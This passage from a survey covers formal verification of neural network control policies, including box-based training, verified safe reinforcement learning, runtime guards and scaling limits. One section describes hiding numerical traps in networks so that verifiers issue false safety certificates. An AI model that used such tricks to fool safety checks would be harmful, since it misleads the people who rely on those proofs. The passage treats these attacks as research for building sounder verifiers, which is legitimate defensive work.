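As with their rounding step, the proof holds only if the deployed system includes the step that maps states to boxes. In the notched version of the running example, the left score drops near 1.905, but no box of width 1 has its midpoint there, so the policy is safe with the mapping in place. If an engineer omits the mapping and feeds in the raw state as both end points, the notch returns, and the policy moves from 1.905 to 2.405.

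### Successors still spread over several boxes

Even with exact actions, the whole model is not exact, because the verifier still has to over-approximate the environment. As on any fixed grid, the successors of one box can spread over several others.

In the running example, moving left from [1, 2) leads to [0.5, 1.5), which overlaps both [0, 1) and [1, 2). The model therefore contains a transition from [1, 2) back to itself. A verifier can still prove safety, because the boxes from -1 to 2 form an invariant. But it cannot prove that x eventually falls below 1, because a run in the model can stay in [1, 2) forever, even though every real run leaves within two steps.

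Jin and colleagues met this problem with a pendulum. They tried to prove that whenever its angle is at most 0, its angular velocity eventually becomes at least 0. The check failed, and they attribute the failure to extra successor boxes. Their other results include these, all without added disturbances:

| Task | Claim | Boxes explored | Time | Search finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | angle stays within 90 degrees | 1,100 | 2 s | yes |
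| Mountain car | car reaches the goal | 1.3 million | 19 min | yes |
| Cart-pole | cart and pole stay within limits | 10 million | 4.1 h | no |
| Four-car platoon | no collisions | 10 million | 6.0 h | no |

The paper marks all four claims as verified, but the last two only on part of the state space. Those two are not proofs for all time, because an unsafe box may lie beyond the ten million boxes searched. The search goes through the boxes in order of distance from the start, so it covers every run up to some number of steps, which the paper does not give. The starting regions are also tiny. The mountain car starts at rest between -0.5001 and -0.5, whereas the usual version of the task starts it anywhere between -0.6 and -0.4.

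With fine enough boxes, all four policies eventually earned about as much reward as ordinary policies. On the pendulum, policies with boxes 0.01 wide did as well as those with boxes 0.001 wide, but on the mountain car and cart-pole, finer boxes led to higher reward. The finest mountain car grid has about 25 billion boxes, but runs from the starting region can reach only the 1.3 million in the table. Using boxes this small has a negligible effect on control but simplifies very little.

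The printed algorithm is flawed because it records a transition only if the successor box is new. This removes every loop, and therefore the runs that could disprove an "eventually" claim. But the software rejected the pendulum claim, so it probably keeps the loops.

### Splitting boxes during training

Choosing the box size in advance is awkward, because the right size depends on a policy that does not exist yet. Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify* (2022), adjust it as they train:

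1. Train the network on a coarse grid.
2. Run it once for each reachable box, record the transitions and check the claims.
3. If every claim holds, stop. Otherwise, halve the boxes where a claim fails, along the variables that the claim mentions, and return to step 1.

The boxes now differ in size, so both end points carry information, and the deployed system needs a search index to find the box for each state.

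Unlike the refinement for planning policies, this process changes the policy as well as the analysis. The tool does not check whether a counterexample is real before splitting a box. A false alarm leads to extra rounds of training, but these give the policy finer control. There is also no proof that the loop ends, since retraining to fix one box can change the actions in others.

The experiments covered the mountain car, the pendulum, cart-pole and three small benchmarks from control theory called B1, B2 and Tora. For comparison, Jin and colleagues trained ordinary networks and gave them to Verisig 2.0, a reachability tool. These are some of the results:

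| Task and claim | Layers × units | Trainify, time per round | Verisig, time | Reward, Trainify | Reward, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car reaches goal | 2 × 16 | 27 s | 46 s | -112 | -116 |
| Mountain car reaches goal | 2 × 200 | 29 s | 3,709 s | -110 | -111 |
| B1 reaches target | 2 × 20 | 89 s | 5 s | -120 | -120 |
| B2 reaches target | 2 × 20 | 1 s | inconclusive | -29 | -26 |
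| Cart-pole stays within limits | 3 × 64 | 3,266 s | not supported | 500 | 500 |
| Tora stays within limits | 3 × 200 | 1,242 s | 6,829 s | 50 | 50 |

The main benefit shows in the mountain car rows, where going from 16 to 200 units per layer hardly changed Trainify's verification time but made Verisig's about 80 times longer. But Verisig was much faster on the small B1 network. The Trainify times are averages for one round, so a policy that needed several rounds took longer in total. On Tora, a round of training took about twice as long as ordinary training, although the paper describes the overhead as small.

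Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and claim, and Verisig proved 8. Six of Verisig's eight failures were on claims of a kind it does not support, so only two reflect loose bounds. In simulation, three of the ordinary policies broke their claims and none of the Trainify policies did. Reward was higher with Trainify in four of ten comparisons, equal in four and lower in two, both on B2.

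The Trainify policies lost reward more slowly as random noise was added to the states, because a slightly shifted state often falls in the same box and gets the same action. Near the border of a box, though, a tiny error can change the action.

A worked example in the paper shows how calculating the environment's transitions can go wrong. The car's position p lies between 0 and 0.2, its velocity v lies between 0 and 0.02, and the policy pushes right. The next velocity is v + 0.001 - 0.0025 cos(3p), so it lies between -0.0015 and 0.0189. Together with the new positions, from 0 to 0.22, this touches four boxes of the original size. The paper instead gives -0.0035 to 0.0165 for the velocity, which leaves out real successors. Its overlap test is also too narrow, because it only checks whether an end of the grid interval lies inside the successor interval. A successor interval from 0.3 to 0.6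 inside a grid interval from 0 to 1 fails that test, so the transition would be missing. The search index has a proper intersection query, so the software may well avoid this second error. The software finds the ranges with SciPy, a general numerical library, and a numerical optimiser can stop at a local maximum and return too small a range.

An independent test was less favourable to Trainify. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, retrained Trainify policies on the same six tasks. The policies satisfied their claims on the pendulum, B1 and B2 but violated them on the mountain car, cart-pole and Tora. On the pendulum, Trainify's average reward was -329, compared with -143 for ordinary training. The Trainify paper reports -131 and -133 respectively.

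Several of these claims differ from the original ones. For example, the mountain car claim is a one-step rule against accelerating left in certain states. The test therefore does not refute the original proofs, but it suggests that the loop may fail to produce a policy that satisfies a given claim. Yang and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that splitting a box lets the policy act differently there but doesn't discourage the bad action. Their tool, Reintrainer, keeps an ordinary network and lowers the reward in proportion to how badly an action violates the claim. They report proofs on all six tasks with no loss of reward, though they were comparing their own tool with a competitor.

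### A linear rule in each box

One action per box suits a policy that chooses between left and right. A policy that sets a continuous force would need many small boxes to vary it smoothly. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (2023), give each box a linear rule instead:

action = b + c1 x1 + c2 x2 + ... + cn xn

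The first layer of their network rounds the state to the end points of its box. The later layers turn those end points into the coefficients b, c1, ..., cn, and a final step combines the coefficients with the unrounded state. Because the rounding is part of the network, nobody can deploy the policy without it.

After training, a program runs the network once per box and records the coefficients. The resulting list of rules is equivalent to the network, and extracting it takes less than 0.05 seconds. The researchers then pass the list to Flow*, an existing tool for differential equations. Flow* still over-approximates nonlinear motion, and it has to split a set of reachable states and follow each part under a different rule if the set crosses a border.

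The action can jump at a border, but linear rules keep the jumps small. The paper gives the four rules of a policy for B2, whose two variables both run from -2 to 2. The largest jump along the borders is about 0.24, where the action is about -4. If each box used the action at its centre throughout, the actions in neighbouring boxes would differ by 3.6 to 3.9. In tests with noisy states, these policies lost reward at about the same rate as ordinary networks.

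Tian and colleagues also counted how many boxes a policy needed to reach a fixed reward. The times below are for networks with three hidden layers of 64 or 100 units, and Polar is a reachability tool that they ran on ordinary networks of the same size:

| Task | State variables | Boxes, one action each | Boxes, linear rules | Time, linear rules | Time, Polar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.3 s | 125 s |
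| B2 | 2 | 100 | 4 | 0.6 s | no result |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 254 | 16 | 151 s | no result |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 412 | 1 | 1,054 s | no result |

Their method verified all 26 policies in the experiments. Polar verified 20 of the ordinary policies, and Verisig 2.0, which does not accept ReLU networks, verified 9. The paper's headline speedup of 438 times is over Verisig on a single core, and the largest speedup over Polar was about 55 times.

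The quadrotor result is less impressive than it looks. The proof covers 15 steps in 12 dimensions, while Polar and Verisig completed only two steps in two hours. But a policy with one box applies one linear rule to the entire state space. With three control signals, that rule consists of 39 numbers, and the hidden layers compute the same 39 numbers at every step. If the verified policy used the single box in the table, the experiment shows that a linear controller is enough for this task and that Flow* can verify it, but not that a deep quadrotor policy can be verified over 15 steps.

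### Exact probabilities for policies that sample

Region inputs are also useful when the policy chooses actions at random. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, train a network that outputs action probabilities for each box, which they call a decision unit, so one run gives the exact probabilities for the whole unit. They build an MDP from these probabilities and compute two kinds of upper bound on the probability of becoming unsafe.

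In the box version of the running example, the probability of moving right from [1, 2) is exactly 0.378. For the original network, interval propagation gave only an upper bound of 0.622.

The environment can still loosen the bound. Moving right from [1, 2) can reach the unsafe set, so the one-step failure bound is 0.378. If the model records whole boxes, a move left can return the run to the most dangerous part of [1, 2), and the two-step bound is 0.378 + 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.613. No real run has a two-step failure probability above 0.378, because a run that has just moved left is too far from 2 to cross it in one move. Boxes of width 0.5 would remove this error, but only because each move in the example happens to map one such box exactly onto another.

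Yang and colleagues report tighter bounds over longer horizons than the best earlier method, with less computation. They also reuse regions based on the decision units to keep the MDP small. When Bacci and Parker merged regions for a similar purpose, some of their bounds became much looser, so the effect of reuse on the bounds here would be worth checking.

### Penalising loose bounds

A network can also keep its ordinary input and learn to be easy to verify. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, use α,β-CROWN during training to enclose the states that the policy can reach after k steps. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, they add a penalty to the training loss. For an enclosure [l, u] and an unsafe interval [a, b], the penalty is

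max(u - a, 0) × max(b - l, 0)

If the unsafe interval is [2, 3], for example, an enclosure of [1.5, 2.5] gives a penalty of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and an enclosure of [1, 1.9] gives 0. The bounds change smoothly enough with the network's weights for gradient descent to reduce the penalty. Training can reduce it by making the policy safer or by tightening its bounds.

Training on a long horizon from the start would fail because the enclosures would be too loose to guide it. Wu and colleagues therefore begin with one step and gradually lengthen the horizon. They keep a list of regions that came close to the unsafe set at earlier steps and continue to train on them, so that the policy does not lose the safety it has gained. To save memory, they compute bounds over a long horizon in stages, each starting from the previous stage's box.

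The proof may still fail for some starting regions. The method groups these regions by the kind of violation and trains a separate copy of the policy for each group. It repeats this until every starting state has a policy with a proof. The deployed system must look up the right copy at the start of each run. The proof covers the policies and the lookup, together with a ReLU network that approximates the environment.

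They compared the results with five methods for safe reinforcement learning that do not train for verification. The baseline columns show the best value that any of the five achieved:

| Task | Steps proved | Steps proved, best baseline | Reward | Reward, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
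| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

A horizon counts as proved only if the proof covers every starting state, which exaggerates the benefit of training for verification in lane following. The baseline with the highest reward there was already provably safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting regions, and covering the last 0.2% came with a 44% drop in reward. Training for verification made a much larger difference on the quadrotor with moving obstacles, where four of the five baselines were not provably safe for 50 steps from any starting region.

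The episodes last 500 steps, far more than the proofs cover. The policies had no failures in simulations from ten million sampled starting states, but for the steps beyond the proofs, those simulations are only test evidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant would give a stronger guarantee.

### Training a robot arm to tolerate a shifted camera

For a policy that acts on camera images, bounding the whole network is usually impractical. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bound only the last part of such a policy. Their robot arm has a fixed camera that may shift up to 1 millimetre along each axis and rotate up to 1 degree about each. A frozen image network compresses the picture to 32 numbers, and a small ReLU network turns these into a block of ten successive arm commands.

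During training, they surround the 32 numbers with a small zonotope and propagate it through the small network. The loss combines the error in imitating demonstrations with a penalty when the zonotope of possible commands is wider than a target. This made the bounds much tighter. After training, the zonotope was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change an attack could find inside the same set. For policies trained in three other ways, the ratio was above 500.

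The final guarantee, however, comes from random sampling rather than from these bounds. Huang and colleagues took 200 starting configurations of one task, drew a random camera position for each, and measured the largest resulting change in any movement command across 16 stored states. They report the second largest of the 200 values as the radius. By split conformal prediction, a standard statistical method, the largest change for a new configuration and random camera position stays within this radius with probability at least 99%. That probability accounts for the random draw of the 200 calibration cases as well as the new case.

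Over three training runs, the median radius was 0.111 with the width penalty and 0.191 with ordinary fine-tuning. Training against attacks gave 0.138, but one of those three policies no longer performed the task reliably. In 100 further tests per run, 99% to 100% of the changes stayed within the radius.

This guarantee limits how much the commands change, but doesn't cover whether the arm hits anything. It leaves out the gripper command and applies only if camera positions and starting configurations come from the same distributions as in calibration. The conformal step would work for any policy, so the set-based training contributes by making the radius smaller. A proof for every camera position in the range would need a guaranteed enclosure of the 32 numbers, but the fixed zonotope used in training covered only 76% to 100% of the test cases.

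The effect on performance also varied by task. In a separate test on ten tasks, the new policies succeeded at least 85% of the time, both with and without a camera shift, on three tasks. The baseline did so on one of those three, where its radius was slightly smaller than the new policy's.

### Retraining or verifying the network as it is

None of these methods can verify a policy that is already in use, because retraining produces a different policy. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies*, Bacci and Parker stress that their method places no limits on training or execution. This matters when a regulator has to assess a network that someone else trained, or when a company has already spent months testing one.

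For the same reason, a speedup from retraining is meaningful only if the new policy performs as well as the old one. The larger mountain car network earns almost the same reward after retraining, and each round of verification takes far less time. The retrained lane-following policy does not perform as well as the original.

Region inputs are a good choice when the state has few variables and the actions are discrete. Such a policy switches abruptly between actions anyway, and the network can be as large as training requires. For continuous control, linear rules avoid most of the jumps. It makes sense to try a single rule first, because if one rule is enough, there is no need for a neural network. Penalising loose bounds is more suitable when the grid would be too large or when the deployed network has to keep its ordinary input.

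A simpler experiment is to put a rounding step in front of the existing network, as Bak and Tran did, and measure its reward again. If the reward stays about the same, the verifier can compute exact actions for every box without retraining.

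## What can make a proved safety claim false or misleading?

A safety proof is about a mathematical object, usually a network that computes with exact numbers in an environment that follows known equations, with a fixed set of unsafe states. If the method is sound, the claim is true of that object, but it can still be false of the built system, or true but irrelevant.

### Rounding in the solver and in the network

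Computers store most numbers only approximately. The common double-precision format keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10^17 gives 10^17 again, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

Suppose somebody adds 10^17 + 1 - 10^17 to the right score of the running example. Its exact value is 1, which raises the right score to 1.5. The left score never exceeds 1, so the policy always goes right and every run eventually passes 2. But a verifier that adds the terms from left to right gets 0 after rounding, so it analyses the original policy, which is safe. If the deployed controller subtracts the two large numbers first, it gets 1, and the system is unsafe despite the proof.

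Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built this trap into a network that classifies handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifts its answer by one digit. They then ran MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on MILP, and let every pixel change by up to 0.1. A change of that size can set off the trap in any image, so the true error rate is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the trap.

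Zombori and colleagues defend against this trap by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion, which doesn't affect the network's accuracy. The two huge weights then no longer cancel. About half the time, this permanently disables the trap. Otherwise the trap still works but the verifier can detect it, and in one such test MIPVerify exposed it on 98.3% of the images. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

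Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) dimmed images until MIPVerify could only just prove that the network's answer was stable, then looked for tiny changes that altered the answer despite the proof. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The cases covered five implementations of the same networks on CPUs and GPUs, and successes on one set of 32 images ranged from 6 to 25 depending on the implementation, so a proof that holds on one machine may fail on another.

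Even an exact verifier can issue false certificates when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked a verifier that uses exact fractions and has itself been proved correct. For three normally trained image classifiers, he found false certificates only for changes to the image of about 0.000002 or less, and none at the usual sizes of 0.14 to 0.3. He then added a bias of a million to each unit of one network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but 24 of those certificates were false. For the worst of the three altered networks, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

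Rounding is probably a minor risk for an ordinary policy whose proof has some slack, but a serious one if the policy's supplier might be hostile.

MILP solvers introduce another error because they accept answers that slightly violate the constraints. *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a manual page for the widely used solver Gurobi, gives a default tolerance of 0.00001 for whole-number variables. In the big-M encoding, a constant M that is too small removes real states and makes the proof unsound, as the example on [-5, 2] showed. A very large M can instead cause a false alarm. If M is a million, the solver can set the switch d to 0.99999, count it as 1, and let a supposedly inactive ReLU output as much as 10. At x = 0.75 in the running example, the left score could then appear to be -9.25 instead of 0.75, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that the policy may go right. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus*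 calls this a trickle flow and describes a setting to reduce it, which is off by default. The tolerance usually produces false alarms rather than false proofs, but it is another reason to compute M separately for each unit.

### Rounding bounds and proof certificates

Verifiers normally handle rounding error with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The bounds can still be wrong if the network adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. Slides by the car-parts maker Continental (2026) give the example of adding 1 twice to 2^53, beyond which double precision cannot represent every whole number. A network that adds the ones separately gets 2^53, because each 1 is lost to rounding. A verifier that adds the ones together first gets exactly 2^53 + 2. Outward rounding does not widen an exact result, so the verifier's interval excludes the network's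 actual output. The slides announce two verifiers that allow for every order of operations.

Murray instead bounds how much rounding can change the network's outputs anywhere in the region, and requires the winning score to lead by that much more. His certifier rejected every certificate that his attacks had refuted, took milliseconds per image, and lost few correct ones except on one of the harder image tasks. He checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

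A verifier can handle a policy the same way, by keeping every action whose score is within the rounding bound of the highest score. If rounding can change the difference between the scores in the running example by at most 0.001, the policy could take either action in states from 0.499 to 0.501. Moving left from one of these states can reach -0.001, so [0, 2] is no longer an invariant, but [-0.001, 2] is, and the policy is still safe.

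Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the exact output must be a multiple of some step and the rounding error is less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact output. For policies that take a box as input, an even simpler solution is to run the deployed network on the deployed hardware once for each of the finitely many boxes and record the action. This assumes that the hardware gives the same result every time, which parallel processors do not always do.

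A proof certificate can expose errors in the verifier. It is a list of steps, output along with the verifier's answer, that a much simpler program can check. To prove that the policy never goes right on [1, 2], the certificate could list three facts: h1 = x, h2 = x - 1, and h1 - h2 < 0.5 if the policy goes right. Substituting the first two into the third gives 1 < 0.5, which is impossible. The checker only has to do this substitution, even if the verifier took a long time to find it.

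The program that checks a proof certificate must be reliable too. Marabou produces proof certificates, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that its built-in checker also uses floating-point numbers. Researchers therefore wrote a second checker in Imandra, a language in which they could run the checker and prove it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

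Certificates can be long, because a verifier stores many intermediate results that the final proof does not need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a way to remove them, which made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. Certificates have also caught real errors. *PICID* (2025), which presents another verifier that produces certificates, reports cases where numerical instability had spoiled part of a proof. The certificate then contained a hole that showed which part of the input region remained unproved.

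A certificate of this kind removes the need to trust the solver, but it still describes a network that computes exactly. The deployed network rounds its results, so the rounding error needs a separate bound.

### When the world departs from the equations

In the running example, a steady wind of 0.6 made a safe policy unsafe without changing the network. The usual protection is a disturbance set, which lists every deviation from the equations that the proof has to survive. Suppose the wind can push x by up to w in either direction at each step, differently each time. If w is at most 0.5, a run that starts in [0, 2] stays in [-w, 2]:

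- From states below 0.5 the policy goes right, and the next state is at most 1 + w, which is no more than 1.5.
- From states between 0.5 and 2 it goes left, and the next state is at most 1.5 + w, which is no more than 2.

The proof correctly fails for disturbances above 0.5, because a wind that always blows upwards then outpaces every move left. Finding the largest disturbance for which a proof succeeds is more informative than a yes-or-no result for one disturbance size.

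Sensor errors need different treatment because they change the network's input but not the system's true state. If the reading can be off by up to e, the verifier has to query the network on [l - e, u + e] but apply the environment rule to the true region [l, u]. In the running example without wind, errors of up to 1 are harmless, but with an error of 1.2, a state of 1.6 can read as 0.4, and the policy then moves right to 2.1.

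Proving that a policy is safe under each of two errors separately does not prove that it is safe under both at once. The example is safe with a sensor error of 0.8 and no wind, and with a wind of 0.4 and perfect sensors. With both, the sensor can read a state of 1.2 as 0.4, so the policy moves right to 1.7 and the wind carries the state to 2.1, which is unsafe.

Some of the mismatch between the proof and the real system comes from the modelling. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) analyses a pendulum whose rate of change stays fixed during each time step, and replaces the trigonometric terms in its equations with polynomials. Wu and colleagues used a trained network as their environment. Unless somebody bounds the difference between the approximation and the real system and adds it to the disturbance set, the proof covers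 only the approximation. A discrete-time proof also doesn't cover what happens between steps.

The disturbance set is an assumption that no verifier can check. For example, a set based on the strongest gust in a month of measurements may leave out stronger gusts that occur later. But a larger set makes the proof harder, as the cruise control results with sensor errors showed.

Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, but real systems change over time. They consider it an open question whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to one closed loop or to a whole set of environments.

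### Proofs about a stand-in for the network

Because networks are hard to analyse, some researchers extract a simpler program or decision tree that imitates the network, and verify the imitation instead. The proof may not hold for the network itself. For example, the rule "go left if x is at least 0.5, otherwise go right" agrees with the notched network in the running example at every state the tester tried. The rule is safe from every start in [0, 2], but the notched network moves from 1.905 to 2.405.

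If a proof covers a substitute program instead of the network, one remedy is to deploy the substitute, as Jain and colleagues' decision trees would allow. Another is to prove that the substitute agrees with the network. When a verifier simplifies a network, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) requires one certificate that the simplified network satisfies the claim and another that it over-approximates the original. For a policy with discrete actions, it is enough to show that the substitute and the network choose the same action throughout every reachable region. If the action is a continuous force, the disturbance set can include differences between the two up to a proved limit.

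Zhu and colleagues use a third remedy, which is to keep both and let the program guard the network while the system runs. Their pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright, with an angular velocity of at most 20 degrees per second, and both must stay below 90. Their method proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a simple form for the program, here a weighted sum of the angle and the angular velocity.
2. Adjust the weights so that the program imitates the network along simulated runs and avoids unsafe states. The result is: force = -12.05 × angle - 5.87 × angular velocity.
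3. Look for a polynomial function of the state that is positive on every unsafe state, at most 0 on every initial state, and never increases when the program is in control. The states where it is at most 0 then form an invariant.
4. If there is no such function, use the failure to improve the program and try again.

At run time, the guard predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If this state is inside the invariant, the system takes the network's action. If not, it takes the program's action instead, which the proof guarantees will keep the system inside. By induction, the combined system never leaves the invariant, whatever the network does.

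In the running example, the simple rule has the invariant [0, 2]. At 1.905, the notched network outputs a move to the right. The guard predicts that this move would lead to 2.405, which is outside the invariant, so it moves left to 1.405 instead.

In simulations of the pendulum, the guard never had to intervene. Zhu and colleagues reported that it added a few percent or less to the running time across a range of control tasks. But the safety claim covers the network and the guard together, so it no longer holds if somebody switches the guard off to save computation. The guard also depends on the environment model, both for the invariant and for each prediction. If there is wind, the guard has to check that every state the wind could produce is inside the invariant. If the program can keep only a small set of states safe, the guard will often override good decisions.

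### Regions drawn from logged runs

Regions can also come from data. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) records runs of a policy, clusters the visited states into regions, and estimates from these runs how often one region follows another. This gives a small graph with readable labels, such as "near the start", which a person can inspect and the model checker Storm can analyse.

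The graph contains only transitions that appear in the log, so it is not an over-approximation. If no logged run of the notched network passes through 1.905, the graph contains no route from there to the unsafe states. Le and colleagues acknowledge this and do not conclude that a policy is safe when Storm finds nothing. They then search for failures with simulations that start in risky states and move towards states unlike those in the log.

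The paper's experiments show how much the result depends on the log and the clustering. The tasks were two navigation problems, Maze and Navigation2, and insulin dosing for a simulated patient. With the paper's preferred clustering method, Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. With k-means, a standard method, it found 2 in Navigation2 and none in the other two tasks, although the policies were the same. After a guard was added that switches to a safer policy when the estimated risk is high, Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still reported 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

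The reported violation counts need some caution. The printed algorithm treats a state as a violation when a trained network estimates its risk to be above a threshold, and the search may have altered that state artificially. Some reported violations may therefore be states that no run reaches or that are not dangerous. Le and colleagues similarly go too far when they say that a violation found by Storm proves the policy unsafe. The path through the clusters may be a false alarm, so someone has to replay it in the simulator before treating it as proof.

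They also offer a theorem, which limits the probability of missing an existing violation to δ. One of its assumptions is that the graph over-approximates everything the policy can reach, or at least marks the starting region of any missing failure as high-risk. That is exactly what a log cannot guarantee. The proof also takes for granted that the search will visit any unfamiliar region that contains a failure, although the experiments allowed only 100 simulated runs. The theorem therefore does not turn the graph into a safety proof. (Some other sampling methods do come with a valid error rate, which is a weaker guarantee than soundness but a real one.)

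Querying the policy does give a proof if it happens at every reachable state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from a finite model of the environment. Beginning at the initial state, they run the network, follow every action that has a probability above zero, and repeat this for each new state. The probability of moving from s to s' is then

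P(s, s') = sum over actions a of: P(a at s) × P(s' after a)

For example, if the policy goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads to s' with probability 0.2, that action contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving to s'. Storm computes the answer from the finished model. The method uses no regions or bounds, so the result is exact for the model apart from rounding. It works with networks of any size because it only runs the network.

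They compared this with following only the most probable action, and with ignoring the policy and allowing any action:

| Task | Probability of | Most probable action only | Policy as it samples | Any action allowed | States, most probable action only | States, policy as it samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | crossing the road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 123 | 496 |
| Avoidance | collision in under 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 625 | 15,625 |
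| Crazy Climber | ever colliding | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8,192 | 40,960 |

In Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the shortcut gives a collision probability of 0 for a policy trained by Gross and Spieker whose true probability is 1.0. The 0 is the probability for a player who always takes the best action. The 1.0 is calculated with no time limit, so it does not show how soon the policy collides.

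The method needs finite sets of states and actions, and a correct model. The Freeway model simplifies the Atari game, with fewer pixels and the player fixed in the middle column, so the result of 0.7 applies to that version. Sampling also removes most of the benefit of building only the states the policy reaches. In all three tasks, the sampling policy reached as many states as there were without a policy.

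### An unsafe set that leaves something out

Even a correct proof about the right system can be misleading if the unsafe set is incomplete. The running example counts only states above 2 as unsafe, so a policy that always goes left satisfies the claim while x falls without limit. If there is a cliff at -10, the system will go over it even though the proof is valid.

A safety proof can mislead when the property it proves leaves out a kind of failure. The cart-pole proof of Bacci and colleagues permits the cart to run off the end of its track, and the proofs about 8-puzzle policies permit a policy to get stuck. In the work of Le and colleagues, the unsafe set comes from a trained estimate of risk. If the estimate is too low somewhere, Storm treats a dangerous region as safe.

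It helps to check several properties of the same model. In Freeway, Gross and Spieker first computed the probability that the player crosses the road, which was 0.7. They then computed the probability that the player turns back to the starting position after stepping onto the road, which was 1. This second result could not have been inferred from the first. For a controller proved safe, a natural second property to check is whether it reaches its goal.

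An easy way to test the unsafe set is to verify an obviously bad policy, such as one that always goes left or never moves. If it passes, the claim is too weak to show that the trained policy is any good.

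## How large a policy can be verified this way?

The work needed for a closed-loop proof grows with network size, the number of state variables and the number of steps. Leading tools now solve problems with up to about a thousand hidden units in the network and up to 12 state variables, most with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. The method determines which of these three factors limits a proof.

### Network size

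Exact analysis of a ReLU network is NP-hard because even a small network can encode a 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x3". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(x3 - x1 - x2) outputs 1 when that clause fails and 0 when it holds. For each variable x in [0, 1], the expression x - ReLU(2x - 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be 0 rules out values that are neither true nor false. The 3-SAT problem has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

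Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark built from such networks. Edoardo Manino generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so the organisers could check the verifiers' answers.

Trained policies are rarely this hard to verify, and the difficulty can differ greatly between two networks of the same size. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of an annual competition for closed-loop tools. In one problem, a robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal, using either of two controllers with two layers of 64 units each. One controller was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained on sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, took 135 and 22 seconds, respectively.

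### State variables

A grid with 100 cells along each axis has 10,000 cells for two state variables, 100 million for four and a trillion for six. The mountain car proof needed 73 seconds of network queries for 341,523 cells. At that speed, 100 million cells would take about six hours and a trillion nearly seven years.

Tools that follow a set of states from a small starting region avoid the grid, but they often have to split that region to keep their bounds tight. The competition's quadrotor has 12 state variables. Six of them start anywhere between -0.4 and 0.4, and the other six start at 0. JuliaReach could prove the claim only when the first six started between -0.004 and 0.004. Covering the original region would take 100^6, or a trillion, boxes of that size, and each proof took about 10 seconds. CROWN-Reach has tighter bounds and needed only 1,024 boxes, which took 58 minutes. CORA finished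 in 33 seconds. The number of variables alone therefore doesn't determine whether a proof is feasible, but loose bounds add much more computing time as the number of variables grows.

### Horizon

A longer horizon adds little work on a fixed grid, because the verifier reuses the same transitions, but it is a serious problem for most other methods. Step-by-step enclosures accumulate error, and a MILP that covers the whole run needs a copy of the network for every step. A policy with three layers of 64 ReLUs has 192 ReLUs, so a 50-step MILP has 9,600.

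Splitting regions partway through a run can tighten the final enclosure. Akinwande and colleagues compared this with splitting only the starting region, allowing 96 pieces in both cases. On two problems, splitting at later steps reduced the enclosure's volume by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 but took 15% to 25% longer.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis from the starting states with backward analysis from the goal. This can shorten the horizon that each analysis has to cover. For example, if every run is inside some set after ten steps, and every run from that set reaches the goal within ten more, then every run reaches the goal within 20 steps.

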